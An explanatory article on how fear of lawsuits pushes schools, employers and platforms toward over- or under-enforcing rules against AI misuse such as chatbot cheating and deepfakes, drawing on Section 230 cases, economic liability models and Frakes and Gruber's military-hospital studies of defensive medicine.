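# How Fear of Liability Shapes the Way Schools, Employers and Platforms Respond to AI Misuse

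## Who can sue over AI misuse, and for what

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. A court can order a liable person or institution to compensate whoever was harmed or to change its conduct. Schools, employers and online platforms can now be sued over AI misuse, which is the use of an AI system to cheat, deceive or injure somebody. A pupil might hand in an essay written by a chatbot, an employee might use an image generator to make a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake picture or video) of a colleague, or a social network user might post a deepfake of a stranger. The school, employer or platform then has to decide, often on poor evidence, whether the person broke the rules and what to do about it, and it can be sued whichever way it decides. Researchers have studied for decades how the threat of lawsuits changes doctors' decisions, but they know much less about how it affects head teachers,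 personnel managers and content moderators.

AI rules are the rules an institution uses to forbid and punish AI misuse. A school's code may bar pupils from submitting generated text as their own work, an employer's harassment policy may cover fake images of staff, and a platform's terms of service may let it delete a deepfake and close the account that posted it. The companies that make AI models have similar rules, called acceptable use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. Twenty-six of the 30 explicitly banned harassment or abuse, but only four banned plagiarism, so schools are mostly left to police cheating themselves. These policies are binding, and a developer can limit or ban a user who breaks one. But the developers seldom disclosed how they enforced them, and neither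 the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government required any enforcement. China required providers to act against illegal uses by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

An institution that enforces AI rules can act against an innocent person, as when a teacher trusts an AI detector and fails a pupil who wrote every word. It can also fail to act against real misuse, as when a manager hears about a fake video of an employee and lets it spread around the office. Demanding stronger evidence protects more innocent people but lets more culprits go. Deepfakes make the choice harder because the evidence may itself be the misuse, and a manager who believes a doctored recording punishes its victim. The employment law firm Littler warns in *Deepfakes and Digital Harassment* of explicit videos falsely attributed to employees and of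 doctored recordings that simulate insubordination.

Under-enforcement means acting against AI misuse less often, or less firmly, than the evidence and the harm warrant. Over-enforcement means punishing, removing, reporting or banning more than they warrant. It can include penalizing people who did break the rules too harshly, as when a school expels a pupil for letting a chatbot tidy the grammar. A single mistake does not establish a pattern of either. What the evidence and the harm warrant is a matter of judgment, so people who agree on the facts of a case may still disagree about which term fits it.

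### What a claimant has to show

Many suits over a failure to act rest on negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) explains that a patient in an American malpractice case must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it by falling short of professional standards, and that the breach caused an injury for which the legal system can provide redress. The dispute is usually over the breach, which depends on the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a careful person or institution in the same position. A doctor can cite clinical guidelines and colleagues' normal practice, but a head teacher dealing with a school's first deepfake has far less to cite, and so less idea of what a court would consider careful.

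Legislatures can reduce the risk that lawsuits pose to defendants, or prevent some suits. A damage cap limits the money a successful claimant can receive; the best-known caps in medicine limit awards for pain and suffering. A safe harbor protects those who follow specified steps from liability. US copyright law has one for websites that promptly remove infringing files after the copyright owner complains. An immunity bars certain lawsuits altogether.

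### Who sues in each setting

Most of the disputes so far are American, and under US law the likely claimants are these:

| Setting | After action against an innocent person | After a failure to act against real misuse |
|---|---|---|
| School or university | The punished student, for breach of contract (private) or denial of due process, meaning a fair procedure (public) | The pupil whom a deepfake depicts, for sex discrimination or negligence |
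| Employer | The punished worker, for breach of contract, discrimination or defamation | The harassed worker, for a hostile work environment or negligent supervision |
| Platform | The banned user, usually for breach of contract | The person whom a post depicts or injures, for negligence or defective design |

The table makes the risks look more balanced than they are. When a student cheats with a chatbot, only the accused student is likely to sue, since a classmate who ranks below the cheater has practically no claim. When a pupil is the subject of a sexual deepfake, that pupil can sue the school under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, and the pupil whom the school suspends for making the deepfake can sue as well.

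Employers face more legal risk from ignoring AI misuse than from dismissing someone wrongly accused of it. Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed "at will", meaning that they can be dismissed for any reason that no law or contract forbids, so innocence alone does not give them a claim. Harassed workers have better-established routes to court, and some have begun to use them over AI. Collin Pearson, a trooper with 19 years in the Washington State Patrol, alleges that colleagues made and circulated an AI video of him kissing another uniformed trooper, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits*. Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, has brought a similar suit. Both contend that their employers did not respond adequately, the ABA Journal reported in *Misuse of AI to create sexually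 explicit, harassing content prompts workplace lawsuits*. Five employees of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, sued in Minnesota in 2024 over explicit deepfakes that a superior had allegedly made from photographs taken at work and from their social media profiles. According to HRO Today, that case settled, so no court ruled on whether the charity was to blame.

None of these claims needs a special law about AI. Title VII, the federal statute against discrimination at work, covers a hostile work environment however it arises, and Littler advises that a deepfake made outside working hours can still create one. A police captain's suit against Los Angeles over an explicit photograph that resembled her shows how little the technology matters. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and Workplace Harassment* notes that the appeals court did not address whether AI had produced the picture,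 although some summaries present it as a deepfake case.

Some disputes concern an employer's own use of AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated by race, age and disability. The judge has refused to dismiss the case and conditionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen in *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit*. The claims rest on public law rather than a company's own policy.

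### Section 230 and the platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, gives platforms unusual protection from lawsuits. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a guide for members of Congress, describes two protections. The first bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and courts have read it to block most suits over what users post, whether the service left the post up or took it down. The second protects good-faith removal of material that the service considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Section 230 does not cover content that the service helped to create, and it has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex-trafficking claims, among others.

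Users who sue over a ban therefore nearly always lose. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, and Jess Miers reviewed 62 US opinions on closed accounts and removed posts and found that the services prevailed, Santa Clara Law reported. Federal judges in California dismissed two more such suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on 28 April 2026, according to *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* on Eric Goldman's blog. The influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate brought one, and Ligon, a candidate for the Georgia state senate whose advertisements and accounts Facebook had removed, brought the other. Neither suit was about AI misuse, but the reasoning also applies to it. Ligon argued that using a moderation algorithm turned the decisions into Facebook's own content. The court answered that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection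 by using an algorithm to help with publishing decisions, provided that the algorithm does not help to create the content. The judges disagreed on whether Section 230 covered an alleged promise of advance notice and an appeal. It did in the Tates' case but not in Ligon's, where the claim failed on its merits anyway.

A victim who sues a platform for leaving a post up also faces a Section 230 defense, though a recent federal law requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes on request. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects AI companies, since a chatbot's answer may not count as information that somebody else provided. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the researcher Peter Henderson noted that Supreme Court Justice Gorsuch had doubted it would apply. Henderson also noted that the more a company shapes its model's output, the weaker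 its case for protection becomes, which might reward a hands-off approach to safety. A company without Section 230 protection would not automatically be liable, because a claimant would still have to overcome free-speech defenses and prove such things as what the company knew. By April 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had observed that claims about published content still met strong Section 230 defenses, while claims about a product's design or safety features sometimes went forward.

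Section 230 gives a company a defense to liability but does not protect it from being sued, although lawyers commonly call it an immunity. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the American West, drew this distinction on 10 August 2026 in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Thousands of suits accuse Meta of, among other things, encouraging addictive behavior in its users. The trial judge had found that Section 230 blocked some of the claims and had let others proceed, and Meta appealed before any trial. The appeals court refused to step in. It reasoned that true immunity from suit protects a defendant from standing trial at all, and that Congress grants it rarely and in explicit words. A company can raise its Section 230 defense again on appeal after a final judgment.

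A platform that would eventually win may therefore have to pay for years of litigation first. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) expects services to take down more of their users' speech as a result. Cope, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free expression online, made this forecast eight days after the ruling. In 1996, Congress had the opposite worry, that fear of liability would discourage services from removing posts. Courts had held services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, which, in the Ninth Circuit's words, "created a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

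### Exposure, fear and defensive medicine

Liability exposure is the chance that a court will hold an institution responsible, together with the losses that would follow. Liability fear is the exposure that decision-makers believe they face. Medicine shows how the two can differ. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that about 31 percent of American physicians have been sued at some point in their careers, and that more than 70 percent of the suits end without a payment to the patient. Insurance usually covers the payments that are made, but it doesn't make up for the time a suit takes or the damage to the doctor's reputation. The typical physician spends nearly 11 percent of a career with a malpractice claim open, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?*, and in the riskiest specialties a suit at some point is close to certain.

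Researchers have measured doctors' exposure to malpractice suits by insurance premiums and state laws, and their fear by asking how they would treat imaginary patients. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that the results conflicted, leaving experts divided over how much unnecessary care the law causes. Even the link between exposure and fear is uncertain. Courtemanche and Garuccio found one study with a strong design in which limits on malpractice suits reduced the pressure doctors felt, and weaker evidence of little or no relationship. Comparable measurements for schools, employers and platforms are hard to find. Their managers learn about the risk largely from news of other people's lawsuits and from lawyers, and law firms that sell advice on deepfakes have little reason to play down the danger.

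Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit. The doctor may order an extra scan or a needless referral so that nobody can later say a step was missed. Or the doctor may refuse risky operations and patients, and sometimes stay away from states where suits are common. Withdrawing entirely from a risky activity, patient or user group to escape lawsuits is called avoidance. In one survey of Pennsylvania physicians in specialties at high risk of suits, more than 90 percent reported practicing defensive medicine, according to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*. These are self-reports, and doctors who resent malpractice law may be quick to blame it.

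Defensive medicine can also have more than one motive. The official definition, in the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, requires only that concern about liability be the primary reason for the care. The behavior may also be rational. Harvard Medical School reported that obstetricians who performed relatively more caesarean sections were less likely to face a claim, although differences between their patients might explain part of that.

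The idea is useful outside medicine because teachers, personnel managers and moderators also make uncertain decisions about other people, who suffer most of the harm when a decision is overcautious. Medicine also has decades of records from places where the law differed or changed, which the other fields lack. The analogy is looser for the direction of the error, because an extra scan is still care, whereas an extra expulsion is a punishment. Avoidance can lead to too little enforcement or too much. A company under-enforces if it stops looking for misuse so as not to know of it, and over-enforces if it shuts out a whole class of users because a few might come to harm.

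Judging whether fear of liability influenced an institution's response to AI misuse requires knowing who could have sued it, and for what, both if it acted and if it did not. It also requires establishing what the institution did and whether the evidence and the harm justified that response. The hardest question is whether the institution would have done the same without the threat of a lawsuit, because of bad publicity, the cost of enforcement or political pressure. This is hard to answer because institutions rarely publish their lawyers' advice, and a scandal tends to attract reporters, legislators and claimants at about the same time.

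## Why the same fear can lead to too much enforcement or too little

Fear of lawsuits can push two institutions in opposite directions, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the probability, given the available evidence, that misuse occurred. Let L_v be the expected liability for ignoring real misuse (v for victim) and L_a the expected liability for punishing an innocent person (a for accused). Expected liability is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by its average cost. If one in fifty wrongly punished students sues, and a suit costs the university $200,000 on average, L_a is $4,000.

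An institution that cares only about lawsuits compares the expected cost of ignoring a complaint, p × L_v, with the expected cost of acting on it, (1 − p) × L_a. It acts when p exceeds L_a/(L_a + L_v), because acting is then cheaper.

Suppose a university suspects students of cheating with a chatbot. The accused can sue and their classmates practically cannot, so L_a might be 4 and L_v might be 1, in thousands of dollars. The threshold is then 4/5, or 80 percent. If the university is 70 percent sure about each of 100 students, it punishes none of them, though about 70 of them cheated. A platform has the opposite incentive if its banned users almost always lose in court but it faces legal trouble for leaving a sexual deepfake online. If L_a is 0.02 and L_v is 1, the threshold is about 2 percent. Given 100 posts that each have a 5 percent chance of being a deepfake, the platform removes them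 all, about 95 of them wrongly.

Whether these thresholds make the university too lenient or the platform too harsh depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Replacing the liabilities in the formula with those harms gives the right threshold. If a wrongful punishment does as much damage as an unpunished offense, the right threshold is 50 percent, so the university is too lenient and the platform too harsh. But if wrongly expelling a student does nine times as much damage as letting a cheat go, the right threshold is 90 percent, and a university with an 80 percent threshold for expulsion is too harsh, even though fear of being sued by the accused has made it cautious.

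The total amount of fear may matter less than its balance, since doubling both liabilities in the formula leaves the threshold unchanged. But most institutions presumably care about people as well as lawsuits, and for them the total does matter. Suppose the university gives each harm a weight of 1 and adds its liabilities of 4 and 1. Its threshold is then 5/7, about 71 percent. If both liabilities grow tenfold, the threshold rises to about 79 percent, because concern about lawsuits now far outweighs concern about harm. The threshold also depends on the liability an institution fears, which may differ from its actual exposure. If a university considers only liability and puts L_a at 4 when it is really 0.5, it will demand 80 percent certainty when its legal interest calls for only 33 percent.

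A change in the law that affects only one side would test this rule. If a legislature gives victims a new right to sue, institutions that know about it should start acting on weaker evidence. If they don't, something other than liability probably drives their decisions. The rule is crude because it assumes that the institution has only two options, that the amount of evidence is fixed, and that the consequences of each mistake are known. Four economic models, all about other fields, loosen these assumptions.

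### Which choice is more likely to go wrong

Defensive medicine can similarly push doctors toward or away from operating. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006; final version 2008), a study of American births, explained what determines the direction.

In Currie and MacLeod's model, an obstetrician decides whether to perform a caesarean section and how much care to take. The operation helps more as the patient's condition gets worse, so the doctor operates on everyone above some level of severity. Legal changes matter only for patients near that cut-off, since the right decision is obvious for the rest. The doctor weighs the benefits of each choice, including the fee, against the chance of making an error multiplied by the liability an error brings. The model also assumes that a change in the law alters the liability for an error by the same amount whether the doctor operated or not,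 which Currie and MacLeod call the uniformity condition.

Extra liability therefore discourages whichever choice is more likely to go wrong for the borderline patient. Suppose that errors occur in 3 percent of these patients if the doctor operates and 1 percent if the doctor waits, and that an error costs $100,000. Operating then carries $2,000 more in expected liability than waiting. If the cost of an error doubles, the difference grows to $4,000, and some doctors stop operating on borderline patients. If waiting were riskier, the same change would produce more operations. A damage cap has the reverse effect. Caesareans paid roughly twice as much as normal deliveries, so a cap might lead doctors to perform profitable operations that fear of lawsuits had discouraged.

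A head teacher who relies on an unreliable AI detector is like the doctor for whom operating is riskier. Punishing produces more errors than waiting, so a general increase in liability should lead to fewer punishments. This prediction assumes that liability rises uniformly for both kinds of mistake, but in cases of AI misuse the law often allows one side to sue and not the other. The decision depends on both how often each mistake happens and its legal consequences, and liability for only one kind of mistake can outweigh a large difference in frequency.

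Currie and MacLeod tested their model on caesareans. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, often the hospital, even if that defendant was only slightly to blame. Many US states have restricted this rule. Currie and MacLeod reasoned that the restriction ties doctors' liability more closely to their own errors and so works like an increase in liability, while a damage cap works like a decrease. The two reforms should therefore move the number of caesareans in opposite directions, regardless of whether caesarean or vaginal delivery is riskier. American birth records from 1989 to 2001 matched this prediction.

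The effect of either reform alone would be much weaker evidence, because one could explain a rise or a fall afterward by supposing that operating or waiting, whichever fit the result, had been riskier. The prediction also assumes that restricting joint and several liability increases a doctor's liability, and other economists had found that the restriction's effect on care could go either way.

### When nobody knows what a court will expect

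The obstetrician in this model knows what counts as an error and what one will cost. Craswell and Calfee (1986) studied how people behave when the standard of care is uncertain, in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. They had set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

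The model assumes that defendants pursue their own gain, are indifferent to risk itself, and can choose any level of caution. A defendant knows the range of standards a court might apply but learns the actual one only after choosing how careful to be. A defendant who falls short pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented.

Uncertainty about liability can lead to too little care or too much. Careless defendants may escape liability, which makes care less worthwhile. But a little more care also lowers the chance of having to pay anything, which can make it worth taking more care than the harm justifies. The invented figures below show how either effect can be stronger. A school can spend one of three amounts on handling deepfakes, and more spending means less harm to pupils.

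| Spending on care | Expected harm | Spending plus harm | Chance of liability if the standard is slightly uncertain | School's expected cost | Chance of liability if the standard is very uncertain | School's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 | 95% | $29,850 | 51% | $19,730 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | $20,000 | 50% | $20,000 |
| $12,000 | $19,000 | $31,000 | 5% | $12,950 | 49% | $21,310 |

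Spending $10,000 is best for everyone combined because it minimizes the total of spending and harm. If the standard is slightly uncertain, spending $2,000 more almost eliminates the chance of liability, so the school spends $12,000. If the standard is so uncertain that a suit's outcome is close to a coin toss, the extra money buys hardly any protection, so the school spends $8,000.

Calfee and Craswell expressed the balance in one line. Let x be how much risk the defendant takes, x\* the best level for society, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court finds x too risky. At x\*, the defendant's gain from taking slightly more risk is

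[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*),

where the primes mark rates of change. The first term is the extra harm, multiplied by the chance of not having to pay for it. The second is the rise in the chance of liability, multiplied by the whole bill. If the result is positive, the defendant takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much. Slight uncertainty concentrates the possible standards near x\*, so F′ is large and over-compliance wins. Great uncertainty spreads them out and shrinks F′. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concluded that excessive care generally wins unless courts' errors vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell also showed that defendants who dislike risk lean further toward excessive care, which probably describes many schools and employers.

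The result depends heavily on the rule for damages. Schwartz describes a rival analysis by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, in which defendants pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. If the best fence around a cricket ground is ten feet high but courts wrongly demand eleven, the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, which costs less than raising the fence. The owner has no reason to overbuild, so uncertainty can lead only to too little care. Schwartz suspected that courts follow this approach when they can separate preventable harm from the rest, and make defendants pay for everything when they cannot. If a school waits a week before acting on a deepfake that had already spread to hundreds of phones, it is hard to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm that would have happened anyway.

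Other scholars doubt that a little uncertainty makes people more careful. Some economists treat the decision as a choice between obeying the law and breaking it. Legal errors in either direction then weaken the reason to obey, since the guilty may escape and the innocent may be penalized anyway. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later law journal article, also departs from Craswell and Calfee's approach and concludes that people tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower.

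An institution that does more than a legal standard requires can punish AI misuse too much or too little, depending on which court ruling it fears. A university that fears a court will find its hearings unfair may hold more hearings, allow more appeals and impose fewer punishments, while a school that fears a court will find its response to harassment too weak may suspend students more quickly and harshly.

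One way to test the model is to see how institutions respond when the law becomes clearer. If a court ruling or detailed guidance settles a standard that had been slightly uncertain, institutions that had been doing more than it requires should relax. If they had seen liability as mostly a matter of chance, they should become more careful. The model would look wrong if the most confused institutions turned out to be the most cautious, at least where courts make defendants pay for all the harm. Such tests are difficult. Schwartz complained in 1998 of having no evidence on how often courts get the standard wrong, or on how potential defendants respond.

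### Why a firm might choose not to look

Even a clear standard can work badly when enforcement depends on finding the misuse first. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argued that liability can discourage a firm from looking for wrongdoing by its own staff, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restated the argument with an example.

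Under strict liability, a firm pays for its employees' wrongs however hard it tried to prevent them. A profit-maximizing firm that faces a fixed penalty for each wrong has a reason to monitor its employees, because monitoring deters some of them and so reduces the firm's liability. But monitoring also creates evidence about the wrongs that still occur, and the government may obtain it. For example, a brokerage's recordings of its traders' phone calls can help prosecutors convict the brokerage itself.

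In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit wrongs if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities discover one wrong in five. The firm can expect to pay 5 × 1/5 = 1 penalty. With monitoring, only three employees commit wrongs, but the authorities discover half of them, so the firm can expect to pay 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 penalties, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two wrongs. Raising the penalty strengthens this incentive, because monitoring adds half a penalty to what the firm can expect to pay.

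The outcome changes if the law makes firms pay only when they have failed to monitor properly. Suppose proper monitoring costs M and the penalty is 2M. A firm that does not monitor can still expect to pay one penalty, or 2M, while a firm that monitors pays only M, so the firm monitors. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that this works only if courts can tell what proper monitoring is, and that uncertainty about the standard can undermine the incentive. They also argue that firms should keep some liability even after doing their duty, so that they have a reason to prevent wrongdoing in ways that no court could specify.

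Strict liability does not always discourage monitoring. If monitoring reduced the number of wrongs from five to two and raised the discovery rate only to one in three, the firm's expected payment would fall from one penalty to two-thirds of one. The firm would have some reason to monitor, but too little, since preventing three wrongs would save it only a third of a penalty. So a firm that monitors its staff under strict liability does not refute Arlen. Stronger evidence against her would be firms that monitored more as penalties rose, even though monitoring exposed more wrongdoing than it prevented. It would also count against her if firms did not monitor more when the law began to reward it. Changes in American law offer chances to check. Federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991 reduce the penalties of companies that carried out certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at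 least 18 states gave some legal protection to companies' internal environmental audits.

The model covers a firm and its workers, so it suits an employer whose staff use AI tools to harass one another or to invent evidence. It fits schools and platforms less well, because pupils and social network users don't act on their behalf. The same reasoning may still apply where liability depends on what an institution knew. If a platform scans private messages for threats, it will have records showing that it knew about each threat it found, whereas without scanning it can say it didn't know. A law that penalized failing to look would remove the advantage of not scanning.

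### Reports that lose their value

An institution that finds something suspicious can also pass the decision to somebody else, as banks do when they report possible money laundering to the authorities. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006; final version 2011) explains how heavy penalties can make such reports useless.

The model has one bank and one government. The bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect sign of whether the transaction is innocent. It can then file a report, which also costs money. The report is too brief to convey how strongly the bank suspects the transaction, and nobody can reconstruct later what the bank's employees knew. The government investigates some transactions, paying more attention to reported ones if reports are informative. It fines the bank only when a transaction that the bank did not report turns out to be money laundering. Reporting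 an honest customer costs the bank only the paperwork.

Suppose 10 transactions in 100 are money laundering. The bank's checks flag 8 of those 10 and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 honest ones. If the bank reports only the 26 flagged transactions, almost a third of its reports concern real criminals. Among the other 74, the chance of money laundering is under 3 percent. Suppose also that a report costs $100 to file and that the government catches one in ten of the launderers the bank fails to report. If the fine is $25,000, not reporting an unflagged transaction costs the bank about $68 on average, so it doesn't file. If the fine is $50,000, not reporting costs about $135, so the bank reports everything. The government then receives 100 reports, 10 of them about criminals, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

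The bank in this example ends up with a threshold of about 2 percent, like the platform that removes nearly everything. Very low fines don't work either, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring at all. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and later fall back to where they started. Takáts called this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax theory on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue. His remedies include lower fines, a safe harbor for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so that the bank bears some of the cost of reporting innocent people. He also argued that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, and that alone would put more pressure on banks. An AI company that expects blame only for the attacker it did not report faces a similar choice when it decides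 whether to refer users who seem dangerous to the police.

The model predicts that when penalties rise steeply and the number of reports soars, a smaller share of reports will lead investigators to real offenders. Takáts found this pattern in the United States. American banks increased their reports by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines also grew. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, and regulators complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves. However, these are parallel trends over a few years, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, changed what investigators were looking for during that time. Takáts also relied on rough estimates to conclude that the amount of laundering had stayed the same.

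Evidence from Italy counts against the idea that any extra pressure on banks produces a flood of worthless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed data on inspections and on the quality of banks' reports. It found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened in some way, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if the Italian banks had been under too little pressure to begin with, since he expected moderate penalties to improve reporting.

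## Military hospitals whose patients cannot sue

Comparing patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot would be the cleanest way to measure how fear of lawsuits changes doctors' decisions. Such comparisons are rare, because nearly every American patient can sue, and damage caps only reduce what a patient can win. The US military health system is an exception. It costs about $50 billion a year and insures service members and their families, some of whom cannot sue for malpractice. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) uses this gap in the law to estimate how hospital care changes when patients cannot sue. Frakes and Gruber published a companion study of births in 2020.

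### Who can sue over military medicine

Before 1946, people injured by federal employees generally could not sue the US government (Figley, 2019). The Federal Tort Claims Act then allowed many such suits, but in 1950 the Supreme Court decided in *Feres v. United States* that service members still could not sue over injuries connected with their service. The Court has reasoned that these suits would draw judges into sensitive military affairs and damage discipline (Congressional Research Service, *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*, 2021). Lower courts have generally applied the rule to malpractice by military doctors, so a soldier cannot sue over a botched hernia operation in a military hospital, even one far from any battlefield.

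The only patients who cannot sue are active-duty service members treated in military hospitals. Soldiers' spouses and children can sue the United States over treatment in the same hospitals, because they are not service members. Soldiers can also sue if they are treated in a civilian hospital under contract to the military.

These patients and their families can still receive disability compensation, life insurance of up to $400,000 and a $100,000 payment for a death on active duty, according to the Congressional Research Service. Figley, who defended the *Feres* rule, argued that military compensation was more generous than the state programs for injured workers. But these benefits do not depend on showing that a doctor was careless, so they give doctors little reason to practice defensively. Since 2020, service members have also been able to file malpractice claims with the Defense Department.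 The military received 597 claims from 2020 to 2024 and approved 20, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), which argues for overturning the rule. Frakes and Gruber's records cover 2003 to 2013, before this procedure existed.

When a soldier's spouse sues over care in a military hospital, the United States is the defendant and pays any award. The doctor presumably worries more about an inquiry and a damaged reputation than about money. Teachers and personnel managers are in a similar position, since the school or employer usually pays.

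### Subtracting twice

Frakes and Gruber analyzed about 2.45 million hospital stays. They measured the intensity of care mainly with the "relative weighted product", a score for the resources a stay uses. They could not simply compare active-duty patients in military hospitals with those in civilian hospitals, because military hospitals may use fewer resources on all patients. Nor could they simply compare active-duty patients with dependents inside military hospitals, because the active-duty patients needed considerably more intensive treatment, judging by their diagnoses, ages and other recorded traits.

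Frakes and Gruber instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes three steps:

1. Measure how much less care active-duty patients receive in military hospitals than in civilian ones.
2. Measure the same gap for dependents. They can sue in both places, so their gap reflects whatever else differs between the hospitals.
3. Subtract the dependents' gap from the active-duty patients' gap. What remains is the estimated effect of immunity.

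The table shows the steps for 1.15 million stays involving urgent conditions. It sets the care of dependents in civilian hospitals at 100 and adjusts for diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses and military pay grade.

| Patients | Civilian hospital | Military hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 100 (can sue) | 96.8 (can sue) | 3.2 |
| Active-duty patients | 103.5 (can sue) | 96.9 (cannot sue) | 6.6 |

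Subtracting 3.2 from 6.6 leaves 3.4, so immunity appears to have reduced care for urgent conditions by about 3.4 percent.

Patients have some choice of hospital, which weakens this calculation. If active-duty patients with complicated illnesses tend to go to civilian hospitals while similarly ill dependents do not, active-duty patients would appear to receive less care in military hospitals even if doctors there never thought about lawsuits.

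Frakes and Gruber therefore relied on the distance from patients' homes to the nearest military hospital, which patients control much less. Active-duty patients who lived more than 40 miles away were 49 percentage points less likely to use a military hospital than those who lived within 10 miles. For other patients the difference was 65 points. Distance alone is imperfect because people who live far from a base may differ from those who live near one. But 15 military hospitals, including Walter Reed in Washington, closed their inpatient services during the study period, which changed the distance for people who had not moved. Most of the closures came from a national program to shut and merge bases.

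When a military hospital closes, active-duty patients who move to civilian hospitals gain the right to sue, which dependents already had. If immunity had been reducing treatment, the intensity of active-duty patients' care should rise after a closure, relative to dependents' care. In areas that lost a hospital, it rose by 3 to 4 percent relative to dependents' care, and the increase coincided with patients' shift to civilian hospitals.

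Some closures hardly affected access to military care. Walter Reed, for example, merged with another military hospital seven miles away. Frakes and Gruber accounted for this in their main method by using the distance to the nearest remaining military hospital, not just whether one had closed.

### What immunity changed

Frakes and Gruber concluded that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Several versions of the calculation gave an estimate of 4.9 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They still called their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because a large sample cannot rule out that something other than the right to sue affected the two groups of patients differently.

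Frakes and Gruber also repeated the calculation on different groups of patients. Immunity reduced care in every version, but by very different amounts.

| Patients included | Hospital stays | Estimated reduction in care |
|---|---|---|
| Without admissions for injuries | 1.84 million | 4% |
| Only people who never moved home | 0.75 million | 5% |
| Only urgent conditions | 1.15 million | 2% to 4% |
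| Only areas that began within 40 miles of a military hospital | 1.36 million | 5% to 7% |
| All ages, including children | 3.40 million | 4% to 13% |

The highest figures deserve the least weight, since children and people over 60 are a poor comparison for soldiers. The figures for urgent conditions cast more doubt on the 5 percent estimate, because they suggest that the true effect could be half as large.

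Immunity had a much larger effect on diagnostic testing, which was 22 percent lower among patients who could not sue, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber counted common tests for each kind of illness, such as electrocardiograms for heart patients and X-rays for orthopedic patients. They left out births because the billing codes for a delivery already include fetal monitoring, the main test.

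The 5 percent figure supports two conclusions about the importance of defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber wrote that fear of malpractice suits is "a key determinant" of how American doctors treat patients. The MedicalResearch.com interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* concluded more modestly that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on health spending. Both can be true because liability can strongly influence whether a doctor orders another scan without explaining much of the country's medical spending.

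### Births

Obstetricians have more reason than most doctors to fear lawsuits. About 74 percent of obstetricians and gynecologists face a malpractice claim by the age of 45, compared with 55 percent of doctors in internal medicine, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* (2020). Many people believe this fear makes them perform too many caesareans.

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, a 2020 study by Frakes and Gruber, found an effect in the opposite direction. It examined 1,016,606 births in military families from 2003 to 2013, 44 percent of them in military hospitals. Doctors performed about 4 percent more caesareans when they had immunity. If a hospital delivered 25 of every 100 babies by caesarean, that increase would mean one more operation per 100 births. Frakes and Gruber again compared mothers on active duty with dependents. MD+DI describes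 the result as a gap between military and civilian hospitals, but such a gap would mix the effect of immunity with every other difference between them.

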